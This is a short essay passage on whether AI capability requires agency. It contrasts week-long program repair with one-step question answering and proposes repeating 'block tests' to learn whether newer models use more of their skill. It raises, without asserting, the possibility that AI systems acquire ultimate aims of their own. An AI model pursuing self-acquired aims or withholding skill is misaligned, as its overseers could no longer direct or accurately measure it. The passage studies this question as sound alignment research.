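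Whether capability requires agency depends on the task. A system can't repair a complex program over a week unless it keeps track of the goal, notices what has failed and tries something else. Some agency is part of the capability for work like that, and removing it would make the product worse. A system needs very little agency to answer a hard question in one step. GPT-6 Astra's horizon without written reasoning is a modest example of this, and a prediction system of the kind Bengio wants to build would be a much stronger one if it worked.

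Even the week-long task only requires a system to pursue a goal that somebody set. None of these tests shows that a system must acquire ultimate aims of its own to become more capable, but they can't rule it out either, because they measure motivation poorly or not at all. Repeating the block tests on each new generation, with harder tasks and with reasoning models included, would at least show whether newer models use a larger share of their skill or are only more skilled.
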